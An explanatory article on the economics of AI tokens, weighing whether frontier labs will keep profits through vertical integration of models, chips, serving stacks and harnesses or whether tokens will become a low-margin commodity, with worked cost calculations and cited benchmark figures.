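# Will AI labs keep the profit from making tokens, or will tokens become a commodity?

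## The supply chain behind a token and the two predictions

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and charge customers for using them, usually by the token, a fragment of text. A token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word (Anthropic, *Pricing*). Frontier labs, or simply labs, are companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. Anthropic alone took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

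Analysts and economists disagree about who will keep the profit from making tokens. Some expect the labs to keep it, because a model, the machines that run it and the software around it work best when one firm designs them together. Others expect tokens to become like mobile data, which everybody needs but earns its producers little. Judging between these predictions takes some knowledge of what each firm in the supply chain does, from making the chips to serving the customer.

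### One request, from the customer to the chip

When a software engineer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find and fix a bug, the engineer types into an application, the product that provides the screen, account and billing. The application relies on a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a work loop so that it can act as an agent. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), by the analyst Ben Thompson, describes how the loop works for coding. The agent directs the model to write code, checks whether the code works, and tries again if it doesn't, all without the user. Each pass through the loop sends at least one new request to the model. The harness includes the history of the job because the model retains nothing between requests.

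The request then reaches the serving stack, the software and hardware that run a trained model for many users at once. Engineers call this work inference, as opposed to training. The serving stack spreads the model over many chips, groups requests from different customers to keep the chips busy, and stores recently processed text for reuse. The model processes the incoming text in bulk, then writes its reply one token at a time. The lab that trained the model usually runs the serving stack. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so any hosting company can run one and sell its tokens.

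The chips stand in data centres, whose size the industry measures in megawatts of electricity. A cloud company often owns the machines and rents them to the lab. A company such as Nvidia designs the accelerator, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI. A foundry, which makes chips that other firms design, manufactures it. Memory makers supply the fast memory that holds the model's parameters next to the processor.

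| Stage | What it contributes | Usual form of payment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The design of the accelerator | Price per chip or system | Nvidia, AMD; Google (TPU) and Amazon (Trainium) |
| Foundry | Manufacture of the chip | Price per wafer, a silicon disc holding many chips | TSMC |
| Memory maker | Fast memory beside the processor | Price per memory unit | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
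| Data centre and cloud | Buildings, power, machines | Rent, often over several years | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Lab | The trained model | Tokens or subscriptions | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Serving stack | Running the model for many users | Tokens | The labs; hosts of open-weight models |
| Harness | Tools, memory, work loop | Usually part of the token bill or subscription | Claude Code, Codex |
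| Application | The product people use | Subscription, fee per employee, or tokens | ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork |

Several firms occupy more than one row. In the engineer's case OpenAI supplies everything from the model to the application.

### How sellers price tokens

Price lists give separate rates per million tokens for input, which the customer sends, and output, which the model writes. They give a lower rate for cached input, which is text the serving stack has already processed and stored. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable general-release model for technical work at $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. OpenAI charges enterprise customers the same input and output rates for GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, but $0.40 for cached input.

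To estimate the engineer's bill at OpenAI's rates, suppose the agent goes round its loop 40 times. In total, it takes in 100,000 tokens of new material, such as source files and error messages, and writes 20,000 tokens. It also resends an average of 50,000 tokens of history on each pass, which adds up to 2 million cached tokens.

- New input: 100,000 tokens at $8 per million comes to $0.80.
- Cached input: 2,000,000 tokens at $0.40 per million comes to $0.80.
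- Output: 20,000 tokens at $40 per million comes to $0.80.

The fix costs $2.40. Without the cache discount it would cost $17.60, so for agents the little-noticed cached rate can matter more than the headline price. Failed attempts also use tokens, so customers care about the cost per task, which is the price per token times all the tokens used to finish one piece of work, including failures. This cost can differ widely between two models with the same price list, or between two settings of the same model. OpenAI warns its customers that higher reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can change the number of tokens.

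Prices vary widely within a single lab. In *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list for developers, a million input tokens cost $10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.10 with GPT-6 Luna. Prices also depend on how quickly customers need the work. Anthropic halves its rates for batches that can wait, while OpenAI doubles its own for Fast mode. Large customers negotiate discounts, so list prices overstate what many of them pay.

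Subscribers instead pay a fixed fee, so the lab bears the risk that some will use far more computing than they pay for. To contain that risk, OpenAI sets both five-hour and weekly usage limits. Thompson reports that Microsoft charges $99 per employee per month for the software bundle it launched alongside Copilot Cowork, an agent product that relies on Anthropic.

The billing unit reveals little about what a customer is buying. Narayanan and Kapur point out in *Up the Stack* that a firm can charge by the token at any stage of the chain. Some of OpenAI's enterprise customers, for example, pay token rates that cover chat, coding and spreadsheet work. A per-token price can therefore include payment for the harness and the application as well as the model.

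### Cost, margin and profit

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. For tokens it is mostly the cost of computing, and it depends on the time period considered. If a lab has already rented chips that would otherwise stand idle, one more token costs little beyond electricity. To serve a lasting increase in volume, the lab has to rent more chips, so the marginal cost includes their rent. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans therefore prefers to compare tokens to mobile networks rather than fibre-optic cable. Most of the cost of fibre is digging the trench once, whereas mobile operators must keep adding equipment as traffic grows.

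Gross margin on tokens is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, before research and training. Economic profit is what remains after all costs, including the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. For example, a hypothetical lab that sells $100 million of tokens and spends $55 million on serving them has a gross margin of 45%. It spends another $30 million on research and training and $10 million on sales and administration, which leaves an accounting profit of $5 million. But its investors could have earned $8 million by putting their $80 million elsewhere at a 10% return, so its economic profit is minus $3 million.

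Whether training is a one-off cost is debatable. Evans treats inference as a marginal cost and training as a fixed one, which enough revenue could in principle cover. He adds that labs train a new model a couple of times a year and that nobody knows how the cost of training will change. If a lab must keep paying for new models to hold its customers, training is a running expense, however the lab accounts for it.

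A commodity is a good that buyers treat as the same whoever makes it, so sellers compete on price. Vertical integration means one firm controls successive stages of production, such as chips, data centres, models and products.

A token can create much more value than its seller captures. Suppose the bug fix saves the engineer's employer $150 of working time, and two labs can each deliver it at a cost of $1.20. If the employer sees no difference between the labs, competition will push the price towards $1.20 and the employer will keep nearly all the benefit. As Garicano and Saa-Requejo write in *Three theses on AI value capture*, "willingness to pay is not the price". A forecast that AI will transform the economy is therefore not enough to predict how much the labs will earn.

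### Two predictions, stated so that evidence can test them

The integration prediction is that labs will earn lasting economic profit because they design successive stages together, and that firms that assemble the same stages from separate suppliers will not match them. It depends on claims about three links between stages, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

Where the model meets the serving stack, a lab that designs its model for the machines that will run it should produce tokens of a given quality more cheaply than an independent host running an open-weight model. If independent hosts match the lab's cost, this part of the prediction fails.

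The test for model and harness is whether the same model finishes more tasks, or uses fewer tokens per task, in its maker's harness than in one that outsiders wrote. Thompson's argument depends mainly on this pair.

A lab that owns its chips and data centres should have lower costs than one that rents them, even after paying to design and build them.

These engineering claims could all be true without the labs earning any extra profit. If three labs integrate equally well, each sells a better token, but competition passes the gain on to customers. So the prediction also requires that rivals cannot soon copy the advantage.

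The commodity prediction is that the price of a token of given quality will fall to its marginal cost, and that profit will move to chip makers, clouds and applications. Labs could not survive if this were strictly true. At a price equal to serving cost, the invented lab above would recover none of the $40 million it spends on everything else. Sellers would drop out until the remaining ones could charge enough to cover training. It therefore makes more sense to test a milder version, in which labs may keep a respectable gross margin but economic profit at the model stage falls to zero or below. A 45% gross margin alone is compatible with either prediction.

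Falling prices don't settle the question either. Narayanan and Kapur note that token prices fall because production becomes more efficient, and that additional demand may more than make up for the lost revenue. Better evidence is the gap between price and cost for models of comparable ability, and the number of customers who leave when one seller charges more. Measurements from 2026 are harder to interpret because demand for computing exceeds supply, and scarcity can support high margins for a while even in a business whose product later becomes a commodity.

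The main writers on the question divide as follows:

- Thompson argues that profit flows to the integrated parts of a chain, and that agents make the labs such a part.
- Evans sees current conditions pointing towards low-margin infrastructure, and thinks something would have to change for the labs to escape it.
- Narayanan and Kapur expect plain token sales to become a commodity, and the labs to escape by selling applications and services that customers find hard to leave.
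- Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the gains to pass the labs by, going to chip and memory makers on one side and, on the other, to organisations that rebuild their work around AI.
- *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) argues that models are becoming commodities while alliances of clouds and labs lock in customers through applications.

The last of these assumed that model capabilities were levelling off, but later releases have kept improving. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 32.4% for the previous version. The argument about customers does not depend on capabilities levelling off.

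### What the labs own and what they rent

Most AI labs rent much of their computing, so they do not yet fit the comparison writers sometimes make with integrated chip manufacturers, which design their products and own the factories. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

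Forlini lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, and all three also compete with Anthropic, invest in it and buy its models. Anthropic has written its own software to distribute work among the four families of chips it rents, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a lab can fit its serving stack closely to hardware it doesn't own. Since September 2026 Anthropic has also been signing leases and purchase commitments for a programme named Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and partners run dedicated data centres for it. The company expects long-term savings, but its control under the programme comes more from contracts than from ownership.

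OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Hsiao's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* described the company as turning from building computing capacity to renting it. In November, Dina's (2026) *TensorWave OpenAI deal* reported that OpenAI would take 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity from the cloud provider TensorWave over six years. OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, but The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* describes talks about installing about 300 megawatts of them in a data centre that OpenAI would lease.

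The alliances between AI labs and cloud companies, which once looked like a substitute for ownership, have loosened. In October 2025, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* grouped the industry into Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google by itself. A year later, Anthropic was renting from all three cloud companies, and OpenAI was looking well beyond Microsoft for computing capacity.

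Google comes closest to the integrated manufacturer. It designs its TPU chips, runs its own data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells products that use them. It also sells the chips to competitors, so rival labs get part of any cost advantage the chips provide. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments as tied to TPUs, and reports that OpenAI plans to buy them and that Oracle will offer them in its cloud.

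## What a token costs to produce, and what scale and custom chips change

Most of the cost of serving tokens is the cost of running expensive machines by the hour. The cost of a million tokens is therefore the hourly cost of the hardware, divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour and multiplied by a million:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

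If a company rents a chip, its hourly cost is the rent. If it owns the chip, the hourly cost is the purchase price spread over the chip's working life, plus electricity, buildings and repairs. The cost per token also depends on utilisation, the share of the chip's capacity that customers use. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour, can produce 1,000 tokens a second and runs at 50% utilisation. It produces 1.8 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $1.67.

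Halving the hourly cost or using the chip fully would each bring this down to $0.83. Neither saving can go much further, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and suppliers will always charge for machines. Throughput, the number of tokens per second, can rise much more. At 10,000 tokens a second, the same half-used chip produces a million tokens for $0.17.

Differences in throughput can outweigh the entire price of a chip. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) compared Nvidia and AMD chips running GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, at 150 tokens a second for each user. Nvidia's chips produced so many more tokens that AMD's would have cost more per token even if the chips had been free, because the host would still have paid for power and space.

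### Measured costs

The hourly costs below come from *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a results page of InferenceX, the public benchmark that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis runs continually on open-weight models. Chip makers and cloud companies donate the machines and help tune the software, so the results show what skilled engineers can achieve. The hourly costs apply to an owner that buys in very large volume and never leaves the chips idle. On that basis, Nvidia's B300 costs $2.26 an hour.

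Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, reported what one B300 can produce when it runs DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, on requests of about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. The chip reached about 1,000, 8,000 or 14,000 tokens a second, depending only on the software. Putting those figures into the formula gives:

| Case | Hourly cost | Tokens per second | Cost per million, fully used | Cost per million, half used |
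|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative chip | $3.00 | 1,000 | $0.83 | $1.67 |
| B300, basic software | $2.26 | 1,000 | $0.63 | $1.26 |
| B300, better software | $2.26 | 8,000 | $0.08 | $0.16 |
| B300, best software | $2.26 | 14,000 | $0.04 | $0.09 |

These are averages over all tokens, and eight in nine of them are input. Input is much cheaper to process than output because a chip can process many prompt tokens at once. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) estimated the two costs separately for Crusoe, a cloud company that was selling R1 at $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. It put Crusoe's costs at no more than $0.226 and $2.955 per million. At those figures, a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would bring in 1.62 cents and cost 0.48 cents, a gross margin of 71%. The estimate leaves out idle time. If customers used only half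 of Crusoe's capacity, the cost would double and the margin would fall to 41%.

In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures from its live service. Over one day it used an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips, an older type, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, for a total of $87,072. The chips processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens, so the average cost was 11 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together. DeepSeek calculated that the day's traffic would have earned $562,027 at R1's list prices, but said its real revenue was much lower because it gave away much of its service and discounted the rest.

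Costs in 2026 are lower, even for bigger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1. SemiAnalysis tested it on replays of real coding sessions, at 70 tokens a second for each user. A million tokens cost 3.7 cents on B300 chips and 0.9 cents on the GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Nvidia chips. Comparing these figures with those from 2025 overstates the drop, because nearly all the tokens in a coding session come from the cache. SemiAnalysis also cautions that its accounting for the most complex set-ups, which the rack relies on, isn't fully comparable with the rest.

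Software improvements alone keep lowering these costs. By November, serving GLM 5.3 on Nvidia's B200 cost 2.9 cents per million tokens, 53% less than in early October on the same chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*.

These figures are all for open-weight models. Outsiders cannot run the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they can only infer what those models cost to serve.

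### What raises throughput, and who can do it

The integration prediction requires that a lab can undercut independent hosts. Its ability to do so depends on which methods of raising throughput need the model designer's involvement.

To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Batching makes tokens cheaper because one reading can serve many requests, such as 50 handled together. Any host with enough customers can do this, but larger batches make each user wait longer, so hosts have to trade cost against speed. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens on the GB300 rack cost 5 cents at 95 tokens a second for each user, 14 cents at 167 and 67 cents at 240. In early 2026 Anthropic began selling a "fast mode" at about 2.5 times the speed and 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues attributed it to smaller batches alone, though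 some users guessed that it ran on new hardware.

Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, whereas writing a reply mostly takes memory bandwidth, because the chip has to fetch so much data for each token. The two tasks interrupt each other on the same chip, so large operators run them on separate groups of chips and can tune each group separately. Free serving software already supports this, so operators don't need the designer for it either.

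**The cache of earlier context.** The host can reuse earlier context only if it sends each new request to the machine that holds the right conversation, and mistakes reduce throughput. In one of Quilici and colleagues' tests, a poorly matched set-up reused 29% of the earlier context when it could have reused 96%, and its throughput was 40% lower than that of a simpler arrangement. More memory also helps. A B300 server, which has 50% more memory than a B200 server, found 91% of the context in its fast memory while handling 384 sessions, compared with 73% for the B200 server while handling 196.

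Hosts can improve routing and add cheaper memory, but the model's design determines how much data they have to store. In many layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the stored data stays the same size however long the conversation becomes, and no host could add that feature to a finished model.

Much of a mixture-of-experts model consists of sections called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. Only the lab that trains a model can choose this design, but the host decides how to spread the experts over its chips. If 32 chips share one copy of the model, each reads only its own part. If they work in groups of eight, each group reads a full copy. Sharing a copy among more chips requires them to exchange data constantly, which is why Nvidia links 72 of them in a rack. Patel and colleagues found that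 at 60 tokens a second for each user, a chip in such a rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as one in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens a second the advantage almost disappeared, because the batches were small enough for eight chips to handle.

**Low-precision arithmetic.** Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the data that the chip has to read. Any host can convert a model this way, at some risk to quality. In Patel and colleagues' tests, R1 scored very slightly better at eight bits than at four, but the test was school-level mathematics and too easy to reveal much. A lab can reduce the loss of quality by training the model to tolerate the rounding.

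In **speculative decoding**, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which saves trips to memory. A host can attach its own drafting model. A better method, multi-token prediction, builds the drafting into the large model, but the lab has to train that part with the rest of the model. In one test of R1, it cut the cost from 25.1 cents to 5.7 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek releases the drafting part with the model, so every host gets the saving.

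Labs have few serving techniques that a good host cannot copy. According to Patel and colleagues, Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, which sell tokens from open-weight models, already combine split serving with widely spread experts, as do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Free software narrows the remaining differences. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements that engineers contributed to open serving projects while using the paper's benchmark as a target, and any host can adopt them.

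A model designer's choices have large effects on cost, but an open-weight release passes those choices on to anyone who hosts the model. A host can't have the model designed to suit its own machines, though. In Sequoia's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the research firm's founder says DeepSeek shaped the experts in its V3 model for one generation of Nvidia chips, and those in V4 for the next generation and for Huawei's chips. Google's TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly, although they run Gemini and much of Anthropic's work well. Google also tunes each Gemini generation to a particular TPU, and the model then runs poorly on older TPUs.

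Patel argues that improving the model, software and chip together can produce a hundredfold gain, whereas doubling each separately would produce an eightfold one. The hundredfold figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. The smaller claim that labs can save money by matching their models to their chips is better supported. Most open-weight models suit Nvidia chips, so their hosts buy Nvidia chips and pay Nvidia's margin, whereas a lab can design its next model around the cheapest hardware it can get. Labs also keep reducing the compute their own models need. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5".

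This supports only a weak form of the first part of the integration prediction. Designing the model and the serving stack together clearly makes tokens cheaper, but labs that give their models away also do this.

### Google's chips

If labs have a lasting cost advantage, it is more likely to come from the hardware. Google has the longest record with custom chips. It has used its own for more than a decade and has run every generation of Gemini on them. Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, costs Google about $1.03 an hour, less than half the cost of a B300.

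*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported the first outside measurements of Ironwood, Google's TPU, in September, running Qwen3.5. At 100 tokens a second for each user, a million tokens cost a company that buys TPUs 18.1 cents, compared with 22.2 cents on Nvidia's B200 and 27.6 cents on the B300. The TPU's tokens were cheaper because the chip cost less per hour, not because it was generally faster.

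Buyers of TPUs pay Google's margin and Google does not, so the same tests also show how much of the saving depends on owning the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* compares the two at a slow, high-volume setting, where a TPU buyer gets 50.4% more tokens per dollar than it would from the B200, and Google gets 76.7% more. Google therefore gets about 17% more tokens per dollar than its customers, so most of the chip's benefit is available to anyone Google sells it to.

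The comparison with Nvidia also depends on the test conditions, which were eight-bit arithmetic without split serving or speculative decoding. Nvidia still leads in four-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood doesn't support natively. Against a GB300 rack that uses split serving, Ironwood without it does reasonably well at the slow and fast ends of the speed range, but in between the rack produces about 30% more tokens per dollar. Ibarra and colleagues expect the gap to close. Google has used split serving on TPUs internally for years, but in September the software for outside buyers was still in private testing and lacked a well-tuned version. Preparing it for Qwen3.5 alone took hundreds of engineering hours. At least for a time, an integrated company gets more from its chip than a customer can, unless the customer can write its own software, as Anthropic does.

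Google shares the design of its chips with other companies. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that Broadcom designs Ironwood and the next training chip, while MediaTek designs the next inference chip. Having several partners gives Google some bargaining power, but each takes a margin.

### OpenAI's chip

OpenAI designed Jalapeño with Broadcom solely for inference. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three open-weight models and reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at peak throughput. These figures are based on each chip's rated power, not the power it drew. Tokens per watt matter to OpenAI because it is short of electricity at its data centres, and a more efficient chip lets it produce and sell more tokens with the power it has.

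Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, argue in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that those are the wrong rivals. Jalapeño will compete with Rubin, Nvidia's newer generation, which was already reaching customers in August. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Rubin but about the same output per dollar, even though it costs $1.47 an hour and Rubin costs $3.61. Rubin's figures included speculative decoding and Jalapeño's did not, so OpenAI has an obvious way to improve its results. However, OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and nobody has published results for long coding sessions, which put much more strain on the cache and the routing.

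Some of the saving comes from OpenAI paying Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's higher one, which has little to do with engineering. Shan and colleagues also reject the common view that Jalapeño was made for OpenAI's models. It ran DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 well, and its engineers only began writing code for one of R1's main components when they prepared for the test. This is evidence against the strong version of the integration prediction, in which the saving comes from matching the chip to the lab's own model. OpenAI says Jalapeño's lead was larger on OpenAI's own frontier models, but gives no figures.

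OpenAI plans to install the first Jalapeño chips by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually through 2027, with most of it late in the year. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), the chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI will continue to depend on Nvidia and others.

### Anthropic, and what leasing changes

Anthropic has reached low costs without a chip of its own. Patel says it trains mostly on TPUs and serves mostly on Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis doesn't include Trainium in its published hourly costs, so there is no independent figure for what Anthropic saves by using it. Nishball and colleagues believe that Anthropic's margin on its Opus models rose even after it cut their price by two-thirds in November 2025. They credit better software on Trainium and Nvidia chips, and newer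 Nvidia chips replacing older ones. Anthropic could make both changes while renting its chips. In August it confirmed that it was looking into designing its own.

Leasing a whole site for years, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do, changes the formula less than owning it would, because the hourly cost still includes the landlord's return. The lab also has to pay whether or not customers come, so it takes on an owner's risk of low utilisation. In exchange, it can fit its software to known machines and keep its suppliers competing. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* says the company deals with so many chip and cloud companies partly because keeping "credible choice" among them helps it hold prices down.

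### The risks of custom hardware

A well-designed custom chip can still save no money, because it also has to be manufactured. Writing in Asia Times in July 2026, the fund manager Nilesh Jasani pointed out that companies making custom chips must compete with everyone else for the same few factories, advanced packaging and scarce memory. Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI, and Shan and colleagues say neither programme has made a successful start.

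A custom chip can lose its advantage if it is delayed, because competing chips improve quickly. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, used results published by Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to estimate that early Rubin systems produce five times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200, their previous-generation equivalent. A custom chip that produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the GB200 would be far behind if it arrived after Rubin.

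Custom chips also carry the risk that models will change. A lab fixes a chip's design two or three years before the chip pays off, and Jasani warns that a chip built for last year's type of model can become worthless. He expects custom chips to take over the most stable work while frontier models continue to run on general-purpose ones. OpenAI chose not to build separate chips for reading prompts and writing replies, because the balance between the two has shifted repeatedly, most recently with agents. Google, by contrast, has split its next generation into one chip for training and one for inference. It can take that risk partly because it controls the models that will run on them.

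AMD's experience suggests that software can be as great a risk as the chip itself. In February 2026 Patel and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X chip was competitive when engineers applied the main serving techniques one or two at a time. But it fell well behind when they combined split serving, widely spread experts and four-bit arithmetic, as the leading labs do.

### Which economies of scale last

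The savings from batching level off at a fairly small scale. In the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 70 tokens a second, the GB300 system reached its low cost with about 530 coding sessions running at once. At the rates SemiAnalysis uses, a full rack of 72 chips costs about $1.5 million a year, which is a lot for a start-up but a tiny part of a frontier lab's budget. A host that can fill a few such racks is already close to the lowest cost per token its software allows.

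Pooling demand keeps lowering costs for a little longer as a host grows. If sessions start independently of one another, random swings in demand shrink, relative to the average, with the square root of the number of sessions. A host with an average of 100 sessions sees typical swings of about 10%, and one with 10,000 sees about 1%, so the larger host needs hardly any spare capacity for them. Scale helps less with the drop in demand at night. In 2025 DeepSeek handled this by switching idle machines to research and training. It used 278 servers at the peak and 227 on average, so paying for the peak number all day would have raised its cost per token by about 23%. A lab always has training to run on idle machines, while an independent host has to find someone else to use them, which makes this one of the clearer cost advantages of being a lab.

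Buying in bulk lowers hardware costs only modestly. Nishball and colleagues found that Nvidia charges large and small customers similar prices for chips but charges small customers more for networking equipment. In their example, a small cloud company paid 94% more than a giant one for networking, which raised the total capital cost of its machines by 10%.

Some costs rise with scale. In tests of MiniMax M3, another open-weight model, small servers produced more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's racks, partly because the software that directs requests became a bottleneck. Its workload grows with the number and length of stored conversations.

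Economies of scale continue in chip design, because a design costs the same however many chips the company makes. A hypothetical programme that costs $1 billion and saves 50 cents per chip-hour would save $17,520 per chip over four years of continuous use, so it would break even at about 57,000 chips. Google projects shipments of 4.3 million TPUs in 2026, according to The Next Web, so its design cost per chip is small. The design cost would be prohibitive for a host with a few thousand chips.

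The cost of writing software for a new chip used to work the same way, but AI is reducing it. OpenAI's engineers used its coding agent to get three open-weight models running fast on Jalapeño in two months, although the chip's original production plan included none of them. Smaller companies can use the same agents, which makes it easier for them to switch from Nvidia to a cheaper chip. They can't spread the cost of a billion-dollar chip design over a few thousand machines, but they can rent Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips at a price that includes the owner's margin.

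## How much better a model works inside its maker's own harness

Independent hosts can copy most of the methods that make tokens cheap, so the integration prediction depends heavily on whether a model works better in its maker's own harness. If it does, customers have a reason to buy both from the lab. If not, an outside company can build the harness and buy tokens from whichever lab sells them cheapest.

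### What a harness does during one task

When the engineer in the earlier example asks Codex to fix a bug, the harness assembles a first request containing its maker's standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may use, any notes about the project, and the engineer's message. The model can't open a file or run a program by itself, so it replies with structured text that names a tool and the file to use it on. The harness checks that the engineer has allowed the action, carries it out and adds the result to the next request. Every later edit and test run works the same way.

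Each result makes the conversation longer, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Some harnesses drop the oldest messages when the window fills. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with many models, instead use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. The Substack writer rickhigh lists other, less visible jobs that a harness does, such as keeping a lasting record of the work, recovering from failures and coordinating several agents.

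These choices affect the bill. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the instructions and tool descriptions at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal research harness that gives the model only a command line. A harness resends this text on every pass, so over the engineer's 40 passes Claude Code's 16,600 tokens add up to 664,000 cached tokens, or 27 cents of the $2.40 bill. The 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent would cost about a cent.

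### Training a model inside its harness

A capable model can work in an unfamiliar harness because the instructions describe the tools. A lab can also train the model in that harness, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic test scores each attempt, and the lab adjusts the parameters to make the choices in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, an early model for its Codex agent, in this general way on real coding tasks, so that it would keep running tests until they passed.

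Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, says that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness" and that OpenAI also shapes the harness around how the model plans, uses tools and recovers from failure. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who quotes Chua, calls this the first acknowledgement from inside OpenAI that it trains Codex models for the Codex harness.

Practice of this kind can leave a model dependent on small details. *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an outside harness that worked noticeably worse with OpenAI's GPT-5 models than with others. The harness's developers fixed this by adding `apply_patch`, the editing tool OpenAI's models had learned to use, and kept the ordinary editing tools for Claude.

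*CoTrace* (2026) alternately improved a harness and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. Other AI models studied Qwen's failures and proposed changes to the harness, and Qwen's successes in the improved harness became training examples. Out of 102 command-line tasks, the number it solved rose from 78 to 88, or to 90 with reinforcement learning. Successes from rejected versions of the harness were useless for training, though there were several times as many. The researchers used the same 102 tasks to decide which changes to keep, which probably inflates the totals.

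Improving both the model and the harness shows an advantage from joint design only if the trained model gains more in its own harness than in others. The researchers tested all four combinations of old and new for one round of changes. The old pair solved 78 tasks, the new model in the old harness 82, the old model in the new harness 82, and the new pair 86. Each change added four tasks whether or not the other had been made, so pairing the new model with the new harness gave no extra gain in that round.

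A different benchmark gave some sign of a real fit between the trained model and its harness. SWE-bench consists of bug reports from open-source software projects, and the projects' own tests decide whether a repair works. On a 300-task version, the reinforcement-trained model scored 36.7% in mini-SWE-agent and 41.0% in its own harness, a gain of 4.3 points. The original model gained 2.6 points from a similar move, so about 1.7 points of the trained model's gain might come from the fit.

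Training a model in a single harness can also help it less in others. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on records from OpenHands, an open-source harness. Training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, by 24.5 points in OpenHands (from 25.2% to 49.7%), 19 points in Claude Code, 8 in OpenCode and 6 in mini-SWE-agent.

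Labs that sell tokens to outside developers have a commercial reason to avoid this. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a model across many small, deliberately varied harnesses so that its skills will transfer. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) lists several other projects from that year with the same aim. These efforts have only partly succeeded so far. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), training in several harnesses brought modest gains in those harnesses and no significant gain in one left out of training.

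### Thompson's forecast and Christensen's theory

In a March 2026 Stratechery essay, Thompson based a forecast about profit on the link between model and harness. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and it drew little attention. In December, Claude Code running the same model could suddenly finish jobs that took hours. Thompson credits the harness, since the model had not changed, and concludes that agents differ mainly in how well their makers integrate the model and the harness.

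From this he argues that profit moves from the modular parts of an industry, which compete on price because buyers can swap them, to the integrated parts. Apple is his standard example, because customers can't buy its software on anyone else's hardware. By the same logic, Anthropic and OpenAI should earn more than seemed likely in late 2025. He excluded Google at the time because it had a strong model but no compelling harness.

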